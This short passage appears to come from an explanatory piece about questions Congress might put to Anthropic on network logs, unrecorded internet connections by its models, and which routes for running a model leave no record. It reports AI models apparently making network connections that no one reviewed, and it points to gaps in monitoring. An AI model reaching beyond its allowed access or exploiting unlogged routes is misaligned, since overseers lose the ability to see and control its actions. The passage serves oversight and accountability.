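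The question about network logs is useful because those logs could have revealed the internet connections even though nobody was reading the models' transcripts. Anthropic can answer the question about the past year only for the cases it recorded. To interpret that answer, Congress would also need to know which routes Anthropic's staff can use to run a model, and which of them leave no record.
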